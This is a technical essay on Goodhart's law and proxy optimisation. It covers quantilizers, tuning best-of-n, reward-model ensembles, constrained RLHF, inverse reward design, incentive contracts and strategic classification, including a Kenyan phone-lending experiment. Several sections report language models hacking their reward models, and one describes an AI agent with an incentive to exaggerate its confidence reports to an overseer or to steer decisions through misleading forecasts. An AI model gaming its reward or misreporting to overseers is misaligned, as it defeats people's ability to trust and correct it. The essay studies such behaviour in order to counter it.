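A quantilizer limits the damage even if M is completely wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by M, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

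expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

If the base policy causes an accident once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000, even if M rewards accidents. Its KL divergence from the base policy is −log q, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit alone doesn't protect against accidents in this way. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, a policy 0.15 nats from the base made an extreme score ten million times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make it at most 1.16 times as likely.

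Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because drawing n times makes any given option at most n times as likely to turn up. This limits the harm from best-of-n when n is small, and reinforcement learning has no such limit.

Choosing q still involves a trade-off. In the earlier example with three outputs, where the rare worst output has the highest M, full optimisation lowers G from 0.74 to 0.40. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks the worst output a fifth of the time and achieves a G of 0.80, while one with q = 50% achieves 0.88. *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, notes that users can set q according to how much risk they accept.

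The guarantee only limits harm, so G may not improve at all if M is a poor proxy for it. The base policy must also be safe. The multiplier applies to each use, so an agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 50% could make a harmful sequence of actions about 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

### Tuning best-of-n

With some measurements of G, a developer can look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune, which needs one calibration sample of responses with both M and G. It converts each M into a percentile u, between 0 and 1, and estimates the average G at each percentile. Since best-of-n picks percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, this is enough to calculate expected G for every n. The best n satisfies

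∫ G(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

As an illustration, let G(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰⁰. G then rises with the score up to about the 96th percentile, where it is 0.95, and drops to 0.5 at the very top. Under best-of-n the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so expected G is

n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 100).

This peaks at 0.87 when n = 15, then falls to 0.74 at n = 100 and 0.54 at n = 1,000. Although M is misleading only among the top 4% of responses, drawing more than 15 responses makes the result worse.

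HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λM). With a small λ, all n responses are about equally likely to be picked, and with a very large one, the highest-scoring response is always picked. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with an artificial G that fell as M rose among the top-scoring responses. Even when G fell only among the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ yielded about 10% more G than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward.

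They also trained small proxies on a gold reward model's preferences and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When G rose and then fell, tuning stopped the optimisation at G's peak. When M conflicted with G from the start, the best choice was to keep the base policy without optimising it.

A third version, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses. For a given average M, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible, which an ideal KL-penalised training run would achieve. Before training, developers could therefore use Best-of-Poisson to estimate where such a run would start to do harm. Real training may behave differently, since Gao and colleagues found that it uses KL inefficiently.

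For best-of-n, expected G has at most one turning point as n grows if average G rises and then falls with the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues state the same limit for any bounded G, but proxy A is a counterexample. With proxy A, expected G rises, falls and then rises again, and it would still do so if G were made bounded by capping it at some extreme value. A tuning method that stops at the first peak could therefore miss a higher one, though with proxy A the higher one occurs only at a very large n.

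The calibration sample also has to grow with n. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring responses, so N measurements of G estimate its result only about as precisely as 2N/n direct trials would. For n = 1,000, 10,000 measurements are equivalent to about 20 trials.

### Can anyone find the peak without measuring the true objective?

A developer cannot locate the true goal's peak from M and KL alone. Two possible goals can be equal on everything the base policy normally produces but differ at the very highest values of M, where one keeps rising and the other collapses. M and KL follow the same path in both cases, but the developer should stop only if the true goal is the one that collapses.

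Each method therefore needs some knowledge of G.

| Method | Guarantee | Knowledge of G required |
|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | A lower limit on the change in G | Its correlation with M under the base policy |
| Quantilizer | An upper limit on expected cost | The expected cost under the base policy |
| Tuned best-of-n | The best n for similar prompts, apart from sampling error | Its value for many responses, including high-scoring ones |

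The angle-based stopping rule also needs an upper limit on the angle between M and G. The χ² penalty and the quantilizer need information only about the base policy, which developers can collect before optimising. These two methods limit harm but do not locate the peak.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model to measure G for calibration. This finds the point where that model's score is highest, which may not be where the results best match what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit even their large reward model.

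One can also check during optimisation whether pushing further would help. For soft best-of-n, and for an ideal KL-penalised policy, a small increase in λ changes average G at a rate equal to the covariance between M and G among the current policy's responses. A little more pressure will therefore help while the covariance is positive, even if the correlation has become weak, and optimisation should stop once the covariance is negative. Detecting a correlation of −0.1 takes roughly 400 measurements of G.

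Extrapolating from weak pressure takes less work but is much less reliable. Suppose a developer measures G for proxy 1 at n = 4 and n = 16, then uses the best-of-n formula to predict the peak. If each measurement is off by 0.03, a typical error with about 1,000 responses, the predicted best n can be anywhere from about 76 to 14 billion, when the true value is 1,400. Stopping at 76 would still yield 93% of the maximum gain, while continuing to 14 billion would yield only about 20%, so an unsure developer should choose the lower estimate.

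## What if whoever is measured responds to the measure?

Teachers, borrowers and employees change what they do once they know the measure, whereas best-of-n selects among replies that already exist, which the choice of proxy cannot change. When the people being measured can respond, whoever chooses the proxy M has to predict that response, because the past data come from a time when nobody had a reason to raise M.

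### Paying people for a measure

Economists model this response as a contract between an employer and a worker. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model, which Feltham and Xie (1994) and Baker (2002) developed further.

Suppose a school employs a teacher who can put effort a₁ into teaching arithmetic and a₂ into teaching reasoning. The effort costs the teacher |a|²/2, where |a|² = a₁² + a₂². The school values a unit of each kind of effort at v₁ and v₂, so its goal is

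G = v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂.

The school cannot observe G or the teacher's effort. It pays a salary s plus a bonus of b for each unit of

M = p·a + noise,

where p describes how strongly each kind of effort raises M, and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The teacher dislikes risk, so a bonus whose variance is b²σ² is worth rb²σ²/2 less to the teacher than its average. The number r measures risk aversion. The teacher therefore maximises

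s + b(p·a) − |a|²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

An extra unit of effort on arithmetic earns the teacher bp₁ and costs a₁, so the teacher stops at a₁ = bp₁. The same holds for reasoning, so a = bp. The teacher's effort depends only on what the school measures, not on v.

The total surplus is the value of G minus the teacher's costs of effort and risk. The salary and bonus only move money between the two sides, so they cancel, leaving

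b(v·p) − b²(|p|² + rσ²)/2.

The best bonus rate and the surplus it produces are

b = v·p / (|p|² + rσ²), surplus = (v·p)² / (2(|p|² + rσ²)).

Because the school can set the salary just high enough for the teacher to accept the job, it gains most by choosing the rate b that maximises the surplus. At twice that rate, the surplus falls back to zero, and at higher rates it is negative.

Without noise, the surplus is |v|²cos²θ/2, where θ is the angle between v and p. The length of p doesn't matter, because the school can offset it by changing the bonus. Baker uses this angle to describe how much a measure distorts effort, much as the angle between reward functions describes how much they differ. At 45°, the school gets half the surplus it would get with a perfectly aligned measure.

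Suppose the school values arithmetic and reasoning equally, so v = (1, 1). A standard test measures only arithmetic, but very precisely. An inspector's grade reflects both, with reasoning at half the weight of arithmetic.

| Measure | p | rσ² | Best bonus | Effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly aligned | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Arithmetic test | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
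| Inspector, no noise | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| Inspector, noisy | (1, 0.5) | 3 | 0.35 | (0.35, 0.18) | 0.26 |

If the inspector's grades are consistent, they are a much better measure than the arithmetic test. If they depend heavily on luck, a large bonus would make the teacher's pay too risky, so the school has to cut the bonus, and the teacher then works less on both subjects. The two measures are equally good when rσ² = 1. Above that, the arithmetic test is better, even though it is less aligned.

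This resembles the choice between sensitivity and alignment in A/B tests, except in why noise does harm. Noise leads a company running a test to launch the wrong changes, whereas it harms the school because the teacher has to bear the risk. If the teacher didn't mind risk, r would be zero and the inspector's grade would be the better measure however noisy it was.

In this example the bonus cannot reduce work on reasoning, because without a bonus the teacher does none. Holmström and Milgrom also considered people who do some work for a fixed salary and whose tasks compete for their time. Suppose the teacher is happy to work eight hours a day and, as the school asks, splits them evenly between arithmetic and reasoning. Pupils need both subjects, so let G be the hours of arithmetic multiplied by the hours of reasoning, which is 4 × 4 = 16. Even a tiny bonus for arithmetic scores gives the teacher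 a reason to spend all eight hours on arithmetic, and G drops to zero. The best contract is a plain salary, even though the school can measure arithmetic perfectly. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for time.

### Setting a bar that people can see

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and changes those features whenever acceptance is worth the effort or expense. Jury wants to accept exactly the people who qualified on their original features. The strategic maximum is the highest accuracy Jury can reach when Contestant responds this way.

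Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose financial score is at least 50. Raising the score by a point costs an applicant a tenth of what the loan is worth, so people will raise it by up to 10 points to pass. If the bank sets the bar at 50, everyone with an original score of 40 or more gets a loan. If it sets the bar at 60, exactly the people who started at 50 or above get one, so the bank makes no mistakes even though many of the scores it sees are inflated.

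This accuracy places a burden on applicants who start between 50 and 60, because they deserve the loan but have to inflate their scores to get it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates this burden with a similar example.

Accuracy also suffers when some people can raise their scores more easily than others. Suppose original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants who started at 50 or above should pass. If half the applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points and the other half by up to 10, a bar at 50 misjudges 15% of them. Bars between 60 and 70 do best but still misjudge 5%, because people with the same final score may have had different original scores.

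The best rule, called the strategic maximum, can be very hard to find when there are many features. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that Hardt and colleagues proved that computing it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Hardt and colleagues also found an efficient method for a natural class of cost functions.

A bank might prefer to keep its rule secret. Applicants then respond to their guess about the rule, and the bank doesn't know what they guess. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues find that a designer can go wrong by hiding a rule but still planning for people to respond as if they knew it.

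Raising the threshold also works for reports of confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent, such as an AI system, that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. A scoring rule rewards accurate reports, but a high report also gets the action approved, so the agent has a reason to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, reporting r when the true belief is q lowers the agent's score by (r − q)² on average, compared with reporting q. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 points to the agent. The overseer should then approve only reports of 80% or more. An agent that believes its chance is 60% would lose 0.04 points by reporting 80%, exactly what it gains from approval, while one that believes its chance is 50% would lose 0.09 and has no reason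 to exaggerate.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty, provided approval isn't worth too much. In this example the limit on approval's value is 0.16, the score an agent expects to lose by reporting 100% when it believes 60%. The overseer must also know what approval is worth to the agent.

A forecaster can also exploit accuracy scoring by steering the decision towards outcomes that are easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20%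 chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one and the forecaster's expected score is higher, at −0.56.

Hudson addresses this problem by using two forecasters and rewarding each one with the difference between its score and the other's. A more predictable outcome then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision. Setting a higher bar would not remove the incentive to steer. Hudson's main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used only a toy environment.

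### Putting less weight on data that people can change

When a score combines several kinds of data, the best weights depend on how people respond to them. Frankel and Kartik prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) that a designer who can commit to a rule should put less weight on data people can manipulate than the data collected under that rule would seem to justify.

To see why, suppose a lender predicts G, which has variance 1, by multiplying M by a weight w. Each borrower inflates M by w times a personal gaming ability g, so that

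M = G + wg.

Inflation grows with w because a higher weight makes each unit of M worth more to the borrower. Gaming ability is unrelated to G and has a standard deviation of 3. The lender knows the average inflation and subtracts it. The mean squared error of the prediction is then

(1 − w)² + 9w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences in G too little weight. The second comes from differences in gaming, which enter the prediction as w × wg.

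| How the lender sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores M | 0 | 1 |
| Fits it to data from before the rule | 1 | 9 |
| Finds the weight that fits the data it produces | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Before the lender adopts the rule, M equals G and looks like a perfect proxy, but giving it full weight is nine times worse than ignoring it. A weight of 0.40 is stable, because a lender who refits the rule to the data it produces gets 0.40 again. The best weight is below 0.40, because a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit to those data and gives borrowers less reason to game M.

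The lender then has to keep the weight at 0.33, even though borrowers game so little at that weight that the new data seem to justify 0.5. If the lender raises the weight to 0.5, borrowers game more and the error rises to 0.81.

Companies often retrain their rules as behaviour changes. In this example, retraining never reaches the stable weight and ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. Each time the lender returns to 0.87, the error on the previous round's data is only 0.13, but the error in use is 5.2. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the same pattern in a simulation with three kinds of data. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the squared error was still jumping between about 8,400 and 1,100, compared with 7 for a rule that anticipated the response.

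Charles Goodhart returned to the problem himself in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In their model, the designer trains a rule on honest data and knows what it will cost people to change each feature later. If raising feature k by x costs cₖx²/2, people raise it by wₖ/cₖ, where wₖ is its weight. Each person's score then goes up by

w₁²/c₁ + w₂²/c₂ + …

When all the costs are equal, this inflation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard method for avoiding overfitting, penalises that sum, so it also limits gaming. When costs differ, the penalty should be larger for features that are easier to change. A feature with a weight of 1 adds 10 to the score if its cost is 0.1, but only 0.1 if its cost is 10.

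Other standard methods can make the problem worse. LASSO, which drops features to keep a rule simple, tends to drop the weakest predictors first, but Björkegren and colleagues show in another simulation that these may be the hardest features to fake.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a rule of this kind on people. In Kenya, many lenders use data from applicants' phones to decide who gets a loan, and about 27% of adults had such a loan at the time of the study. Borrowers have reason to game these systems. One fraudster studied a lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

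Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how each person used the phone, including calls and texts but not their content. In some weeks, participants got a flat payment so that the researchers could see how they normally behaved. In other weeks, the researchers paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

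The researchers used these payments to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. A reward of one cent per text led to about 29 extra texts a week, while one cent per call led to about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

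The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. They compared a LASSO rule with a robust rule that accounted for the cost of changing each behaviour. The table gives the reward for each action, in cents, when the target was income.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost of changing it | LASSO rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
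| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are hard to change, and cut the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters.

Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula in plain words and had a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Those without the formula tended to guess wrongly how high earners behave, and they made fewer calls and sent more texts. Those who saw the LASSO formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts a week, both of which the formula rewarded, though both estimates are imprecise. Across all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula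 and 39% when they didn't.

The next table shows the typical error, which is the gap between what participants received and what the researchers would have paid if they had known each person's true characteristics.

| | LASSO rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule looked slightly worse on the original data, so anyone comparing the rules only on that data would have rejected it. Once participants knew the formula, its error was 11% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

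Revealing the LASSO formula increased its error by 23%. Revealing the robust rule instead gave an error only 9% higher than that of the hidden LASSO rule. A rule designed for openness therefore loses much less accuracy, which matters for lenders who argue that they must keep their rules secret.

The rules predicted poorly in absolute terms. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and even the robust rule's error of $4.13 was larger than its average payment of $3.54. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which rule withstands gaming than of whether either is good enough to use.

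The model behind the robust rule was also only partly right. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust rule when participants could see the formula, close to the actual figure. For the LASSO rule it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64, so participants' gaming raised the error much less than expected. Each challenge lasted only a week, and people who depend on a score for years may learn to game it better.

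Measuring the cost of changing each behaviour took months of payments. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyan phone users would respond. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues report simulations of rules based on the guesses. For income, these rules still captured about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs would have given, but for intelligence they made almost no difference.

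A simpler approach is to drop every feature that people can easily change. In the researchers' simulations, this did worse than the robust rule, because such features can still provide useful information when given a low weight.

### When is a response an improvement?

Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the responses in Kenya were gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, gives another example of gaming from Indonesia, where a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning them by 16% in a later survey so that they would seem poorer. A response can also be what the designer wants, and the paper gives the example of exams that lead students to study and learn.

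In the contract model, improvement is effort that raises both M and G, and gaming is effort that raises only M. Suppose v = (1, 0) and p = (1, 1), so the second activity is gaming. The worker then puts half of their effort into gaming, and the best possible surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a scoring rule can lead people to improve rather than game the score. In a version of its main example, a student has a fixed number of hours. An hour of study adds 1 point each to a test mark and a homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 1.5 points to the homework mark.

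If only the test counts, a student gains more by cheating than by studying. If the grade is the sum of the test and homework marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5, so the student studies. Both marks are easy to game, but studying is the most efficient way to raise them together.

Now suppose cheating and copying each add 3 points an hour. Twenty minutes of each produ
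 the same marks as an hour of study, so a student who wants higher marks will never study, whatever the weights. A more complicated formula would not help. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a simple weighted sum can bring about any pattern of effort that can be achieved by a rule that never penalises higher marks.

The teacher can still make cheating less effective. If supervision cuts the gain from cheating on the test to 1.2 points an hour, the student will study as long as the test makes up between 67% and 83% of the grade. The student does better by copying homework if the test counts for less than that, and by cheating on the test if it counts for more. The best weights therefore depend on how easily people can fake each measure, as in the Kenyan experiment, but here the aim is to change what people do as well as to predict it.

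Even pure gaming can be informative if the people who game most are the ones the designer wants to find. An aid programme may ask applicants to queue for hours, which does nothing to reduce poverty, but people who badly need the money are more willing to wait. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a robust rule should put more weight on the behaviour in such cases. It should put less weight on the behaviour if the people who find it easiest to game are the least deserving.

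A designer cannot distinguish improvement from gaming by watching M, because both raise it. Data from before the rule don't settle the question either, since they show which behaviours go with a high G but not which cause it. The designer needs a separate measurement of G after people have had time to respond. When contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the answers to the final test, a second test with different questions would have been enough to show whether the pupils had learned the material.

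## Do several proxies, or doubt about the goal, do better than one fixed proxy?

A developer can apply the idea of a second test during optimisation by scoring every response with several reward models. Alternatively, they can keep one proxy but treat it as uncertain evidence about G.

### Combining reward models

An ensemble is a set of models that developers train separately for the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into a single M:

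- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Suppose each of five reward models behaves like proxy A, which equals G except for a false bonus of 10 on one option in 10,000. If the models' errors are independent, an option with a false bonus almost always gets it from only one of them. The mean score is then 2 too high, the lowest score is correct, and the third rule's score with λ = 0.5 is 6 too low, because the variance is 16. The table gives the expected G from best-of-10,000, where the highest achievable value is 3.9.

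| Rule | Independent false bonuses | Shared false bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean of five | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Worst case of five | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.9 | 1.6 |

If all five models give the bonus to the same options, their scores never differ, so no rule for combining them helps. If they share only a tenth of their false bonuses, the worst-case rule still achieves 3.5 with 10,000 candidates but only 1.8 with 100,000, so the ensemble delays the problem without removing it.

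For ordinary noise, the mean is a better rule than the lowest score. If the five models' errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the error of the mean has variance 0.2, while the error of the lowest score has variance 0.45. But if the models share half of their error variance, the error of the mean has a variance above 0.5 however many models the developer adds.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters as G and trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, the final G was about 30% higher with ensembles than with a typical single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. G never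 fell when the ensemble's scores were combined using the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did fall with noisy labels when the scores were averaged.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it without noticeably lowering G. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which removed a significant part of the gain.

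### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

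Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the optimised summaries higher than the base policy's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble differed in pretraining, 87.3% when it differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less, and the mean usually did about as well as any other.

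The worst-case rule also requires the members' scores to be comparable. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one member might add 5 to the score of every response to a particular prompt. That member would then rarely give the lowest score, so it would have little effect on the result. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

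They also found errors that no ensemble removed. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers with lists rose to roughly 50%. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, so raters had shown no preference for them. One ensemble led to summaries that were twice as long, while another, trained for factual accuracy, led to short summaries that left out most of the numbers.

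Disagreement between models is a good sign of uncertainty about responses similar to the training data. But optimisation takes the policy far from those data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An evaluator can share these errors. A language model that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model, which had trained on the same data as the ensemble.

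Later work has mostly tried to reduce the resources that ensembles need. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, note that developers have to train and maintain several large models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need fewer resources, in which members share most of one network or developers average the parameters of several reward models. However, members that share a pretrained network are more likely to share its errors. Duan and colleagues instead use one reward model that represents its own uncertainty and builds each score from a small number of factors, which makes it less likely to rely on features such as length. They report that this model substantially reduces overoptimisation.

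*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to fit human preferences while giving low scores to the responses that a policy selects for their high scores, and it does not rely on disagreement. In principle this could correct the bias towards lists, because lowering the score of lists would barely worsen the fit to data in which raters were indifferent to them. It could not correct a bias that the raters had.

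### Capping each reward

Several proxies can also measure different parts of G, like the composite metrics that companies use in A/B tests. Each proxy may then stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), using GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality served as G.

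When they optimised either reward alone, G rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which G peaks that reward's proxy point. To find the best combination, they fitted a surface to G as a function of both rewards. The surface did not peak where both rewards were at their proxy points.

A simple example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the rewards x and y partly measure the same thing, and

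G = 4x + 4y − x² − y² − xy.

When y is zero, G peaks at 4 with x = 2, and when x is zero, it peaks at 4 with y = 2. Setting both rewards to 2 also gives G = 4, so raising the second reward to 2 adds nothing. G is highest at x = y = 1.33, where it reaches 5.33.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the policy to bring each reward to its cap while staying as close as possible to the base policy. Training automatically raises the weight on a reward when it is below its cap and lowers the weight when it is above. In their best version, the weight can become negative, which penalises the policy for exceeding the cap.

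This version reached a higher G than ordinary training with fixed weights when both methods had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the caps 10% too low or 10% too high reduced G, so the method needs fairly accurate proxy points. A search that adjusted the caps during a single run saved much of the computation, but it sometimes settled on a local peak.

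The experiment used only two rewards, and finding the caps required measurements of G. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to one learned reward model, estimates the proxy point several times and uses the most conservative estimate. Another weakness is that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies during training, not for the last policy, which developers deploy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops a method with a convergence guarantee for the last policy.

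### Treating the proxy as evidence

A cap still assumes that each reward measures the goal accurately up to a certain value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a proxy as evidence about what its designer wants. Designers usually check a proxy in a few situations they have in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want in any other situation.

In their example, a designer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that takes her proxy literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

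The robot can instead start with several candidates for G and update their probabilities using Bayes' rule:

P(G | M) ∝ P(G) × e^(β·G(b)) / Z(G).

Here b is the behaviour that Alice's proxy M produces on the training map, and G(b) is how good that behaviour is if the candidate G is her true objective. β measures her skill at designing proxies. Z(G) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. A candidate therefore gains probability if Alice's proxy leads to better behaviour, by that candidate's standard, than most alternatives would have.

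Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass route, some proxy would lead the robot along each, and β = 1. Under one candidate the grass route is worse by 2, and under another it is better by 1 because it is shorter. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. The probability that she would write such a proxy is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 under the first candidate and 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 under the second. If the two candidates were equally likely at first, the one that penalises grass now has a probability of 77%.

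Her proxy provides no such evidence about lava, because neither route crosses it. If the robot began with a 10% probability that crossing lava lowers G by 10, that probability stays at 10%. Suppose a new map offers a shortcut through lava that adds 2 to G before any penalty for lava. The expected gain is 2 − 1 = 1, so a robot that maximises expected G still crosses. A robot that judges each route by the worst plausible candidate for G scores the shortcut at −8 and goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning.

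They tested it in Lavaland, a gridworld, or simple map of squares. The literal robot went through the lava and the cautious one avoided it. In another test, two sensors that had agreed during training disagreed about whether certain squares were targets. The literal robot went to those squares, but the cautious robot chose a target on which both sensors agreed. The method also worked when Alice had not given the robot a category for lava and it had to detect the unfamiliar terrain from raw observations.

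The same caution would make the robot avoid a new surface that was better than dirt. The inference also takes a lot of computation, since Z(G) requires working out what the robot would do under every proxy Alice might have written. For a language model, developers would have to specify which of countless possible conversations they had in mind when they chose the training signal.

Writing more proxies can reduce the doubt. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot infers one objective that explains all of them. If Alice also wrote a proxy for a map with lava, the robot would learn what she thinks of lava. Unlike the members of an ensemble, these proxies carry different information because she wrote them with different situations in mind.

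### Does it help just to know that Goodhart's law applies?

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong asks what an agent should do if it knows the proxy M but knows nothing about the true goal G except that Goodhart's law applies. If M is as likely to overrate each policy as to underrate it by the same amount, the expected value of G equals M, so the agent should maximise M.

But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually expect more than random error. They expect maximising the proxy M to leave the goal G lower than a default policy would. If so, M must overrate the maximising policy, relative to the default, by more than the gain in M. Expected G then no longer equals M, so the agent should maximise something else. The assumed error must also be largest for the most capable agents, because they can raise M furthest.

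A commenter objects that the agent could switch to a slightly different policy that exploits M in another way. Suppose the default has M = G = 0, policy X has M = 10 and policy Y has M = 9. For X, G is equally likely to be 20 above or 20 below M, and for Y, 18 above or 18 below. If the agent learns that X is worse than the default, it can infer that G is −10 for X. If Y's error is unrelated to X's, expected G for Y is still 9 and the agent chooses Y. It returns to the default only if it thinks the two errors are more than 75% likely to have the same sign. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on some knowledge of how errors on different policies are related.

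The argument works well, however, when the problem has enough structure. In another commenter's example, the goal is G = x + 2y and the proxy is M = x, where x + y can be at most 20 and the starting point is x = 2 and y = 10. Raising x increases G from 22 to 30 at x = 10. Beyond that point y has to shrink, and G falls to 20 by x = 20. The commenter argues that knowing about Goodhart's law would not tell anyone when to stop, because if y mattered less than x, it would be right to keep raising x.

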